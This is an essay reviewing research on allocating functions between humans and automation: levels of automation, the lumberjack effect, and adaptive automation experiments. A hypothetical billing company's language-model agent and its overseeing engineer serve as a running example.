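Software agents that use language models are often easy to direct, because an overseer can type a correction in ordinary English. It is harder to see what they are doing and predict what they will do. An agent can write pages about its plan and still omit a key assumption, and it may act differently the next time it gets the same instruction. Dekker and Woods, like Johnson and his co-authors, were not writing about such agents, but their argument doesn't depend on the machine being a robot or an autopilot.

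### Who acts and who answers for the result

Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, still allocate functions but widen what the allocation must cover. They distinguish taskwork, which the job requires whoever does it, from teamwork, the coordination that a particular division of the taskwork requires. Writing letters to overcharged customers is taskwork. Telling the agent which customers have already complained by phone is teamwork, and is unnecessary if the engineer writes the letters herself.

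Building on this distinction, Feigh and Pritchett require each party to be capable of every function it receives and of the whole set together, including the teamwork. An engineer who can check one fix properly may be unable to check forty a day while answering questions from three agents. They add that many important properties appear only in detailed simulation or actual operation, especially when the parties' work is tightly coupled. They want designers to allocate functions deliberately, before anyone builds the technology and interfaces.

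This largely answers Dekker and Woods. The new coordination work has its own rows, and a designer can reject an allocation because that work is too demanding.

A companion paper, *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, develops measures for eight kinds of problems, including automation that interrupts people, incoherent allocations, and mismatches between responsibility and authority. In such a mismatch, one party carries out a task but another is answerable for the outcome, a problem David Woods had identified in 1985.

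In *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015) simulated three aircraft arriving at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport to study cases where one party carries out a task and another is responsible for the result. They use "authority" to mean the duty to carry out a task, which is narrower than the right to decide, approve or stop. They divided the work into eight blocks, such as speed control and route management, and gave each block either to the flight crews or to an air traffic controller. They tried five ways of assigning authority and the same five ways of assigning responsibility, making 25 combinations. Whenever one party had authority and another had responsibility, the simulation gave the responsible party an extra monitoring task.

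The five ways of assigning who acts happen to form a ladder. The crews perform none of the eight blocks in one arrangement, then three, four, five and finally all eight, and no step takes back a block that an earlier step gave them. A single level would therefore identify the division of tasks exactly, but not how much the controller has to monitor. When the crews perform all eight blocks, the controller has to monitor none of them if the crews also answer for them all, and all eight if the controller does. Only five of the 25 combinations have no mismatch between who performs a block and who answers for it. So even where profiles can be ranked without difficulty, the overseer's job depends on who answers for each block, which neither the ladder nor the profile includes.

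Ijtsma and colleagues found that the total demand on each party depended more on who was responsible than on who acted. I wouldn't rely heavily on that result, because they assumed that monitoring occurs whenever one party acts and another is responsible, and their simulated crews and controller never made mistakes or ran late. A real controller might skip some of the monitoring and still be responsible for actions nobody had watched. The simulation is more informative about timing. In one arrangement, the controller's tasks peaked between 350 and 480 seconds into the run, and heavy monitoring began at three moments, one of them at 480 seconds. A designer looking only at the list of tasks would have missed the monitoring.

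They also counted how often one party needed information that another had set. Excluding monitoring, this was highest when the crews and the controller shared the work about equally. This may be because an even division splits more pairs of functions between the parties. Four functions make six pairs. None is split if one party performs all four functions, three are split if the work divides three to one, and four are split if it divides two and two. Not every split pair needs much coordination, however.

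Nobody can discipline a software agent or hold it liable, so when a function is labeled "agent alone", the agent performs it but a person is still responsible for it. If the billing company's agent sends the letters alone, the person responsible must either monitor them, which is work that the profile leaves out, or answer for letters that nobody has read.

### The defence of levels

David Kaber, an engineer who helped develop one of the best-known sets of levels, defended them in the lead paper of a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that he acknowledged several criticisms, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes and that they address the wrong design question.

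Kaber's remedy was to add to each level a description of how people respond to it, covering their performance, workload and situation awareness in both normal and abnormal conditions. As an example, he added such descriptions to the car industry's levels of driving automation. They would include some of the changes in human work that Dekker and Woods thought lists left out.

But such an account applies only to one arrangement. The sign-off engineer and the footstep operator may both work at level 5 and need different things, so a detailed description of one is no use for the other. Jamieson and Skraaning, who also criticize levels on experimental grounds, warn that splitting levels by stage or function risks producing a theory of unique cases instead of general predictions that designers can use. By their account, Kaber also argued that levels are "handy" and that researchers have no suitable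 replacement. They reply that the lack of a replacement shouldn't protect a model that predicts badly. That seems right if a company wants to know how its engineer will perform, but it is a weaker objection to using levels as short names for arrangements that somebody has already described in full.

I think Kaber makes a better case in his 2019 talk. He treats the rival methods as tools for different phases of a system's life. Designers would use levels at the concept phase to find feasible allocations, coactive design to work out the details, and interdependence analysis to test whether the automation works well with people. They would keep watching how people and machines actually divide the work once the system is running.

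The order makes sense, but it has a risk. If the billing company settles on "agent plans, human verifies" and only later finds that its review page can't show the plan, it may decide that rebuilding the page costs too much. Kaber himself warns against using retrofits or training to make up for bad design. Some of the interdependence analysis therefore has to happen while the allocation is still cheap to change.

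In Kaber's summary, Mica Endsley replied to him in 2018 that levels are useful but designers need a model that covers more factors. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) presents one, the human–autonomy systems oversight model, which brings together research on situation awareness, monitoring, trust and the difficulty of taking over. The level of automation is one variable in the model, and the interface is another. A company whose overseer is struggling could therefore improve her interface without changing the agent's authority.

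Endsley's notion of a level is also closer to a profile than the word "level" suggests. *Situation awareness and the future of automation* plots the level of autonomy against function, with settings that run from fully manual, through aids for carrying out actions and making decisions, to supervisory control and full automation. When each setting applies is a separate choice. This supports using levels as settings for separate functions, but not the idea that one rank for the whole agent is enough.

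### A list with its links

The remaining option is to keep the list of functions and write down the links between them. *Designing by Degree*, by van Tuijn and colleagues, takes a similar approach to human–automation teams. It combines levels of automation with team design patterns, diagrams that show a team's roles, responsibilities and coordination. The billing company could manage with something simpler. This is how (2,1,0,1) might look with its links:

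| Function | Who does it | What the engineer must be able to see and change | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Agent alone | Sees the diagnosis and the rule for picking customers, and can change either | The engineer |
| Tool use | Agent, with approval | Sees the exact change and can refuse or undo the release | The engineer |
| Verification | Human | Sees all test results and billing records, and can hold the release until she has finished | The engineer |
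| Communication | Agent, with approval | Sees the letters and the list of recipients, and can edit both | The customer service manager |

The last column shows that the customer service manager is accountable for letters that the engineer approves. The company should either have the manager approve the letters or make the engineer accountable for them.

I don't think the objection shows that functions can't be separated at all. An interdependence table begins by dividing a job into steps, so it also needs boundaries that are clear enough to work with. The objection does rule out treating a bare profile as a full description of the overseer's job. A profile that includes the links between functions avoids that problem and, unlike a single level, contains what the engineer needs to know.

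It is also more work, because four functions have twelve possible links, counting each direction separately, and somebody has to decide which ones matter. Sheridan wrote in the 2018 special issue that designing large human–automation systems would remain mostly "a matter of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". Even a careful table will have gaps that people find only when they use it.

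The links also need maintenance. If an update removed the agent's rule for picking customers from the review page, nobody's role would change and the profile would stay at (2,1,0,1). But on the invented figures above, uncaught errors would rise from 10 to 26 in every 1,000 runs.

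## Experiments that fix which functions are automated

Nobody has measured the billing company's error rates, but researchers have spent decades measuring how people cope when automation takes over parts of a job. In a typical experiment, they give several groups the same task, automate more of it for some groups than for others, and keep each group's automated functions the same for the whole session. At some point they make the automation fail, then compare each group's performance before and after the failure.

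Many of these researchers expect a trade-off called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply to critics. In this trade-off, more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but people who had more of it do worse when it fails because they have lost track of what the system was doing.

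A single level would give the billing company most of the information it needs if the size of the fall depends only on how much people automate, but the company needs a profile if the size depends on which parts they automate.

### Eighteen experiments on one scale

Wickens and colleagues had tested the effect in 2014, in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments from 1990 onwards. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at rank 0 and later stages or higher levels of automation at higher ranks.

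The same conditions were also ranked on each outcome, such as how quickly people found faults. Two conditions tied unless the original experiment had reported a statistically significant difference between them. Kendall's tau then measured how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if the outcome rises with every step up in automation, –1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if it has no overall tendency either way.

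To calculate tau, one compares the conditions in pairs. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people recover from a failure equally well with the lowest and middle degrees but worse with the highest. One of the three pairs ties. In the other two, the more automated condition has the worse result, so each counts as –1, for a total of –2. To allow for the tie, one divides this total by √(3 × 2), because three pairs differ in automation and two differ in outcome. Tau is –2/√6, or about –.82.

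This method ignores the size of a difference. Losing two seconds counts as much as losing two minutes if both losses are statistically significant. An experiment with only two conditions can score only +1, 0 or –1. An experiment too small to detect a real difference counts as a tie, which pulls the average towards zero. The meta-analysis used ranks anyway because few of the original reports gave effect sizes.

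| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | –.34 |
| Routine performance on a side task | 8 | +.29 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | –.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | –.29 |

A minus sign is good news for workload and bad news for the other outcomes.

The evidence is strongest for the benefit to routine performance. Five of the nine experiments on return-to-manual performance found worse recovery with more automation, three found practically no relationship, and one found better recovery. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, stayed level in four and rose in two. The workload average is weaker than it looks because its t value of –1.28 does not reach the published table's threshold of –1.36.

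Earlier researchers had recommended medium levels of automation as the best compromise. The 2014 results gave little support to that advice, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk as well as benefit.

### The step from analysing to choosing

The most direct evidence about functions comes from six of the 18 experiments, in which some people had automation that only gathered or analysed information, while others had automation that also helped to choose an action. For the comparison between these two kinds of automation, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and –.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with +.51 and –.34 overall.

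The proposed explanation is that people remember what they work out themselves better than what they are given. Someone who chooses each action therefore keeps a better understanding of the system and can take over more easily. On this view, the billing company could let its agent read the logs and work out why some customers pay twice, but the engineer should choose the patch.

Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, with taus of –.82 and –1, so the average of –.90 is weaker evidence for that advice than it would be if all six had measured it. The details of those two experiments matter much more than the average. Both came from the same laboratory in Berlin, used the same simulator and tested engineering students.

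### Fault-finding in a simulated space capsule

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) put 56 students in charge of a simulated life-support system in a remote space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions in range until one of nine faults occurred, such as a leaking valve, and an alarm came on. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair, while keeping up with two side tasks.

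Each student belonged to one of four groups of 14:

| Group | Finds the cause | Chooses what to do | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Student | Student | Student |
| Diagnosis aid | Computer | Student | Student |
| Advice aid | Computer | Computer | Student |
| Action aid | Computer | Computer | Computer, once the student confirms |

Verification was the student's job in every group. Students with an aid could open the raw readings to check the diagnosis, and the experimenters had told them to do so because the aid was not perfectly reliable.

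The experiment had five blocks of 40 minutes, with six faults in each. Everyone worked manually in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups had their aids in the middle three. With any of the aids, students diagnosed practically all the faults correctly, compared with 81% to 86% in the first block.

The action aid was the most useful while it worked. Students who had it took an average of 20.9 seconds to identify a fault, compared with 28.3 seconds for the diagnosis group and 28.5 for the advice group, even though all three aids supplied the same diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues conclude that students accepted a diagnosis faster when the computer was going to do the rest. The action group also skipped more of the checking on the hardest faults, where a proper check meant trying a control and watching what happened.

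When the aids were no longer available, students in all three groups diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster. Students who had worked with the diagnosis or advice aid, and had controlled the oxygen level by hand throughout, controlled it better in the last block than in the first. Students who had worked with the action aid controlled it slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this difference weak, and the significant result comes from a comparison that combined the diagnosis and advice groups.

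The results follow the pattern in the worked example, where the two lower degrees of automation tie and the highest does worse, and the meta-analysis reports a tau of –.82 for this experiment. The loss appeared only when the computer began to carry out actions, although the boundary is supposed to fall earlier, where the computer begins to choose them. Tau would still have been –.82 if the advice group had done as badly as the action group, so it can't show which function caused the loss.

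The –1 comes from an experiment with 32 students that the Berlin laboratory published in 2011. It compared only the diagnosis aid with the action aid, so it also can't separate the effect of automating the choice of an action from the effect of automating its execution. The students worked one session by day and one at night, after more than 20 hours awake, and those with the action aid had much more trouble going back to manual work at night than by day. This is a useful warning for a company whose engineers take over from an agent at 4 a.m., but it is narrow evidence for a general rule about which functions to automate.

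The two experiments support keeping people involved somewhere between the diagnosis and the action, but they don't show that choosing the action is the part that matters.

### Handing over the action itself

Other experiments also found that problems arise when people stop acting for themselves. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, by Manzey and colleagues, cites a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which people had to do a planning task without a decision aid after using one. They took longer to decide, and the effect was largest in a group whose expert system had worked much like the action aid.

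*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) tested several ways of dividing the functions of a dynamic control task between a person and a computer. The participants were students with no side tasks. According to Manzey and colleagues, they had difficulty returning to manual work particularly after using aids that carried out actions for them.

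Yet in the 2014 meta-analysis, this experiment has a tau of +.03 between degree of automation and return-to-manual performance, which is almost no relationship. Both results can be right if some of the arrangements in which the computer carried out actions ranked low in degree of automation and others ranked high, because tau would then miss the harm. Two other results don't fit the lumberjack effect either. The effect predicts that more automation reduces situation awareness and workload, but in this experiment more automation went with better situation awareness (+.60) and higher workload (+.80).

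*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a military experiment on leaving one important action to a person. In a simulated aircraft, either the pilot did everything, the computer did everything, or the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots made more tracking errors when they did everything than with either form of automation. They responded faster on a monitoring task when they shared the work with the computer than when the computer did everything.

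The paper concludes that pilots should keep the final decision to release weapons, and that performance alone justifies this. The billing company makes the same kind of choice if it lets its agent prepare customer letters but has the engineer send them. But the comparison doesn't show that weapon release is the right function to keep, because pilots might have stayed just as alert if they had identified the target and left the release to the computer.

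### When the automation is wrong but keeps working

In most of these tests the automation stopped working and people had to do its job. A language-model agent can stop working too, but it can also carry on and be wrong, possibly without anyone noticing. The Berlin experiment also tested wrong output. At the end of the fourth block, after 18 correct diagnoses in the experiment proper, the aid gave a wrong one.

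Six of the 14 students with the diagnosis aid followed it, as did seven with the advice aid and five with the action aid. In the manual group, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly without help. Having the computer's diagnosis clearly made people worse at diagnosing this fault, but how much the computer did afterwards made no detectable difference.

The groups were so small that a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. By a standard calculation, researchers need about 58 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 50% to 25%.

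Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the errors. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading once the readings stopped making sense, while those who missed it spent no more time than usual. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. For the billing company, a record of the engineer opening every test result is therefore poor evidence that she verified the fix.

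Two earlier experiments did find that the kind of help mattered. In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder tested how airline pilots responded to ice forming in flight, which needs a different response on the wings than on the tail. One aid showed where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do about it. With either aid, pilots responded correctly more often than with no aid when the aid was right, and less often when it was wrong. Wrong information did more damage when it came with a recommended action. Pilots followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

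Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had people make simulated command and control decisions. They compared an aid that organised information with three aids that gave different amounts of help with the decision itself. All four improved decisions when the aids were accurate but made decisions less accurate when the aids were wrong, most of all with an aid that named a single best option.

These results seem to conflict with the Berlin experiment, where wrong advice did similar damage with every aid. One possible reason is that all three Berlin aids made the same mistake in the same function, diagnosis, and left the student to check it, while the aids for pilots and commanders differed in whether they recommended a decision. If this explanation is right, the risk from a wrong answer depends on which function produced it and who checks that function. However, these experiments were not designed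 to test this, and the small groups in Berlin are a simpler explanation.

The way a person gives consent may also matter. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues on nearly the same task. It compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out after a fixed time unless the operator vetoed them. These are roughly levels 4 and 6 on the ten-level scale. People with the veto aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and did better when the automation later broke down.

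Part of the reason may be that operators with the veto aid gained nothing by hurrying, because it waited the same time whatever they did. With the action aid in Berlin, a student who confirmed quickly finished quickly. The comparison is imperfect because the groups were under different time pressure and practice had strong effects. Even so, a company that wants its engineer to read a fix before release could try making her wait a few minutes before she can approve it.

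Experience of failure helps too. In earlier studies by the Berlin laboratory, 21% to 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and people who had never seen the aid fail during training checked it less. In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues found that seeing the aid fail had a stronger effect than seeing it work properly. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained people on failures beforehand, so its averages describe people facing their first failure. An engineer who has practised on deliberately faulty fixes might do better.

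### Licensed operators and the nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning object that the meta-analysis mostly measured students after a few hours of training. Only four of its 18 experiments tested anyone else. One recruited military personnel for a task outside their expertise, and another gave active-duty personnel a futuristic task that overlapped only partly with their work. The third tested air traffic controllers, and the fourth tested the airline pilots with icing on their aircraft.

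In these four experiments, routine performance improved with more automation for the pilots, got worse in one of the military experiments, and didn't change in the other two. Only the experiment with controllers measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no effect. So the evidence in the meta-analysis that more automation harms return-to-manual performance comes entirely from experiments with students.

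Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the lumberjack effect may hold for simple work, but they object to using it to design control rooms. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports their own test of the effect, in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. More automation didn't reduce their workload or make them worse at handling failures.

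Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The automation was a computer system that helped crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. In the failure scenario, a valve in the plant didn't close, but the support system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns people whose automation fails, and it's quite plausible that a better support system would help a crew deal with a stuck valve.

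They had four other complaints:

- The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures.
- It measured whether operators knew which readings were important, which is different from knowing what those readings currently were.
- It had eight crews per condition, which may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The operators' own ratings of how far automation took them out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.

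The complaint about which system failed seems to show conclusively that the nuclear results don't refute the lumberjack effect, but the results are still relevant. The billing engineer has to cope both when her agent misdiagnoses the double charge and when the agent works properly but the bank's payment system rejects half the refunds. The Berlin experiment is a better guide to the first case, and the nuclear experiment to the second. More automation may be harmful in one case and helpful in the other, and an autonomy level doesn't distinguish them.

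The complaint about situation awareness is also fair, but it applies to both sides. The meta-analysis combined direct tests of awareness with indirect signs, such as people following bad advice, but an operator might know what state the system was in and still trust the wrong recommendation.

The argument continued in 2024, when Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a taxonomy of automation failures. According to a commentary, the taxonomy is a good basis for future research, but some of its definitions overlap and it doesn't connect causes with effects. The commentary also recommended Bayesian statistics for experiments like the nuclear one. When a conventional test finds no significant effect, it's unclear whether there is no effect or too little data. A Bayesian analysis can compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, which is especially useful when researchers can recruit only a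 few licensed crews.

Nobody has yet shown whether experienced professionals suffer the lumberjack effect in realistic conditions. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open.

### Drivers who supervise their cars

Newer evidence comes from car automation that ordinary people use. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. The studies compared manual driving with systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Nineteen studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

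In the terms used for agents, the car takes over tool use and the driver keeps verification. Average mental workload differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between manual and automated driving (95% confidence interval –0.08 to 0.15). Drivers rated automated driving as less demanding in studies that gave them a side task in both modes, but their ratings showed no clear difference in studies without one.

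Drivers' attention changed more than their workload. With the automation on, they looked away from the road and other relevant areas more, by about half a standard deviation. Vasta and Biondi suggest that supervising the car bores some drivers, who then look for something else to do. Their results on workload and side tasks showed signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones, but their finding on glances did not.

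It is less certain that drivers actually do more of other things, such as texting. In simulators they did much more (0.76 standard deviations), but that figure comes from only three groups of participants. On real roads the difference was 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

These results agree with only part of the lumberjack effect. Automation took over a large part of the driving and drivers paid less attention, but it didn't reliably save them effort. The meta-analysis can't show how well drivers would recover from a failure, because it excluded studies that looked only at drivers taking back control. It also can't compare different degrees of automation, because all the systems shared the same division of work.

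It does show that automating one function can affect how well people perform the functions they keep. Drivers watch the road with or without the automation, so verification would be marked "human" in both profiles, but they watch less well when they aren't steering. The plan-and-check engineer, who gives her agent a plan and then waits while it edits and releases the code, may have the same problem.

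### Would a profile have predicted more than a rank?

The 2014 meta-analysis supports each side only in part. Its boundary result suggests that a company should know which functions it has handed over. But it found that boundary by putting all the conditions on one scale, which predicted routine performance fairly well.

The conditions explain much of this success. In most of the experiments, each higher level of automation kept the functions already automated and added a later stage. At successive levels, the Berlin computer diagnosed faults, then also chose actions, then also carried them out. With conditions ordered this way, the rank identifies the profile of automated functions, so an experiment can't show that one predicts better than the other.

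The Berlin experiment favours the profile over a single rank, because the harms did not all grow as the aids' rank rose from 1 to 3. All three aids supplied diagnoses, and students followed the wrong diagnosis at similar rates with each. Only the group that had stopped controlling the oxygen by hand failed to get better at it.

All three aids took over diagnosis, yet students didn't get worse at diagnosing, which even a profile wouldn't have predicted. They had kept checking the readings, which probably gave them enough practice. If so, people lose the skills they stop using, and a person who properly verifies an agent's diagnosis can stay good at diagnosing. The billing engineer would then need practice mainly in tasks she no longer does at all, such as releasing a fix by hand. However, this explanation came after the results, and the students' control skills declined only slightly.

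A fair test would compare two arrangements that a single autonomy scale can't rank. In one, the agent diagnoses the double charge alone and the engineer chooses the fix. In the other, the engineer diagnoses it and the agent suggests a fix. Researchers could give each group a wrong answer from the agent, and later take the agent away halfway through a release. If one group caught more mistakes and the other recovered better from losing the agent, no single ranking of the two arrangements could predict both results.

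They would also need harder checks than those in the space capsule. The capsule's aid chose among nine known faults, and a student could usually expose a wrong diagnosis by opening two to four readings. A language-model agent can propose a fix nobody has seen before and explain it convincingly, and the engineer may not know which readings would prove it wrong.

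## Experiments that move functions between human and machine

An allocation profile can change during the work. The billing company could let its agent verify its own fixes on most days and give that job to the engineer every Friday, or whenever she seems to be losing track. Automation is called adaptive if the system decides when functions move, and adaptable if the human decides, as when a pilot turns an autopilot on and off.

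*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) lists three traditional ways to divide the work: give each function to whichever party does it better, automate everything possible, or choose the cheapest arrangement. A designer can settle any of these before the system goes into use. Adaptive and adaptable automation also raise the question of when each party should have a function. Supporters hope that people who get a function back from time to time will keep the benefits of automation and still understand what it is doing.

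### What sets off a change

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) sorts the triggers for adaptive automation into critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, models of the operator, and combinations of these. The table adds workload and the operator's own choice, with invented examples from the billing job.

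| Trigger | Billing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule or model | The engineer verifies every tenth fix herself | Takes no account of how she is doing today |
| Critical event | She takes over any release that affects more than 1,000 accounts | Somebody has to foresee the event |
| Measured performance | She takes over verification after missing several planted faults | Needs many observations to be accurate |
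| Measured workload | The agent takes over routine letters when she falls behind | The help may itself add work |
| Brain or heart signals | The same, when a headset or heart monitor indicates strain | Needs equipment, and the signal doesn't show the cause |
| Operator's choice | She presses a button | She has to notice that she needs help |

How much to change is a separate decision from what triggers the change. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu compared performance and heart rate as triggers, and also compared moving a whole function with changing only part of it.

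### Ten minutes of manual control

The best-known result comes from *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). Participants flew three 30-minute simulator sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine readings, and they had to notice when the automation failed.

In the control groups, the engine task stayed automatic throughout. In one adaptive group, everybody took it over for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In the other, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard took it over at that point.

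During the first 40 minutes with automation, all the groups were poor at detecting failures. After the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures for the remaining 40 minutes or so of the experiment. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* takes the experiment as evidence that full automation turns a task into an extra monitoring duty instead of removing it, and that people perform this duty badly over long periods.

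Both adaptive groups improved, so a fixed schedule seems to have been enough. A schedule is convenient for a company because it needs no measurements. It is less clear why the ten minutes worked. Handling the engine readings may have reminded people what normal readings look like, or the change of activity may have made them more alert. Testing a group that took a ten-minute break instead would help distinguish these explanations. If the break worked as well, it would be a much simpler remedy.

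Timing mattered in a later one-hour simulation with 24 pilots from Embry-Riddle University, split into three groups of eight. The tracking task was hard for the first and last 20 minutes, like take-off and landing, and easy in between. One group had help with tracking during the hard periods and took over the engine task for ten minutes during the easy one. The second group had the same changes at the wrong times, so it took over the engine task when tracking was hard. The third group had no changes.

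The well-timed group did best on all three tasks and reported the lowest workload. Its pilots also kept detecting more engine automation failures after giving the task back. The badly timed group did no better than the group with no changes. Pilots took manual control at the same time as they got help with tracking, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the benefit. The results suggest that giving a function back to a person is useful only when they have attention to spare.

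### The same signal can call for opposite changes

In the 1996 experiment, people who monitored poorly got more to do, whereas in the 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who missed things got less to do. Both rules can make sense, because a person may miss things through boredom or overload. An engineer who overlooks three planted faults may have seen nothing go wrong for a month, or she may be approving forty fixes a day. Having her do verification by hand would probably help in the first case and make things worse in the second. The company can't tell from her performance alone which function to move, or in which direction.

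The 2009 experiment put 16 young adults in charge of a simulated uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle. In missions lasting five minutes, they identified targets from the aircraft, sent the ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio messages and watched a map for icons that moved. The automation could take over target identification. Each person worked under three conditions:

- With manual control, the person identified the targets for the whole mission.
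- With static automation, the computer took over halfway through.
- With adaptive automation, the computer took over halfway through if the person had noticed fewer than two of the first four changes on the map.

The results are for the second half of the mission, except for workload, which people rated at the end.

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
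| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Participants noticed 14.9 percentage points more map changes with adaptive automation than with static automation, a relative increase of about 35%. The paper gives the increase as 54% in one place and 34% in another. Scores on the situation awareness questions did not differ statistically significantly between the two conditions.

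The benefit of automation over manual control is convincing, but the extra benefit of adapting it is much less so. Each of the 16 people flew four adaptive missions, and in 60 of those 64 missions the computer took over, giving them the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. Sparing people help they didn't need can therefore explain little of the adaptive condition's advantage, and excluding the people who hadn't received help didn't change the statistical results. Something else must explain most of the gain, but it can't be identified from this design.

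Four observations are also very few for judging a person. If each change is independent, someone who notices 60% of changes on average will notice fewer than two out of four about 18% of the time, and so get help by mistake. Someone who notices only 30% will notice at least two about 35% of the time, and so mistakenly get no help. A billing company that planted four faults in a month's fixes would make these mistakes at the same rates.

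### Moving one stage at a time

Most early experiments on adaptive automation moved monitoring or tracking tasks between human and machine. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) tested whether it matters which stage of information processing moves. Forty students, in five groups of eight, played a simplified air traffic control game. They searched a radar screen through a small movable window and had to clear each aircraft to land before it reached the airport or hit another aircraft. Clearing an aircraft took one click to open a radio link and another to issue the clearance.

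One group had no help. Each of the others had help with one stage, which came and went:

| Stage | What the computer did while the help was on |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Moved the window around the screen and could lock it onto an aircraft |
| Analysing it | Showed a table with each aircraft's speed, distance and risk of collision |
| Selecting an action | Showed a table of aircraft in order of priority |
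| Carrying it out | Issued the clearance without the second click |

The students also had to keep a pointer on a gauge within a safe range on a second screen, and their score on this task determined when the help came on. Kaber and colleagues took a falling score as a sign that the radar task was too demanding. The help came on when a student's score dropped one standard deviation below their average in training, and went off when it rose one standard deviation above that average. Changes came only at the end of a minute and without warning, and on average the help was on for 26% of the time.

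Students did better on the gauge when they had help acquiring information or carrying out actions than when they had help analysing information, which suggests that they were less busy. In the second of two 20-minute trials, the group that had help carrying out actions also did better during its manual periods than the group that never had help. Kaber and colleagues conclude that people adapt more easily when information gathering or action shifts between human and machine than when analysis or decision-making does. *Adaptive Automation of Human-Machine System Information-Processing Functions* (Kaber, Wright and colleagues, 2005) is a journal version of the work.

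The comparison between stages is not entirely fair. Groups with help in acquiring information or carrying out actions handled five aircraft at a time, while the other two aided groups handled six. Kaber and colleagues chose these numbers after pilot tests to make the workload roughly equal. If they misjudged it, the error would favour the two stages with fewer aircraft, which are also the two that did well.

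The experiment also had no group whose automated help stayed on throughout, so it can't show that moving a function between human and machine is better than leaving it automated. Kaber and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Hilburn and others that made this comparison with experienced air traffic controllers. The controllers' mental workload rose less when a planning aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on or always off.

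How the trigger failed may be the most useful result for a designer. Students with the analysis table did worse on the gauge when the table was on, probably because it gave them more to read. The rule turned the table on to relieve a busy student, but the table made the student busier, which made it harder to reach the score that would turn it off. A company could easily make the same mistake by sending its engineer a long AI-written summary of every change whenever she falls behind.

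### When "carrying out the action" means two different things

In *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005) tested situation awareness with a more complicated version of the game. They stopped the simulation at random moments, blanked the screens and asked about the three most important aircraft. Only eight people took part, but each tried every kind of help.

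People perceived the aircraft best when automation helped acquire information. They understood the situation slightly better during manual periods than during automated ones, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062).

The results for manual periods differ from those of 2002, when carrying out actions was the best stage to automate. In 2005, people landed more aircraft by hand in trials where the automation had acquired or analysed information than in trials where it had chosen or carried out actions. The task, the number of participants and the automation had all changed. The automation saved one click per aircraft in 2002, but in 2005 it took over every aircraft within 20 nautical miles of the centre of the radar screen.

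In both experiments, this is called automating action implementation, the last of the four stages. Likewise, a company that says its agent has "tool use" could mean that the agent runs a command the engineer typed or that it handles the whole release. The name of a stage or function is too broad to predict how well a person will work once that function is returned to them.

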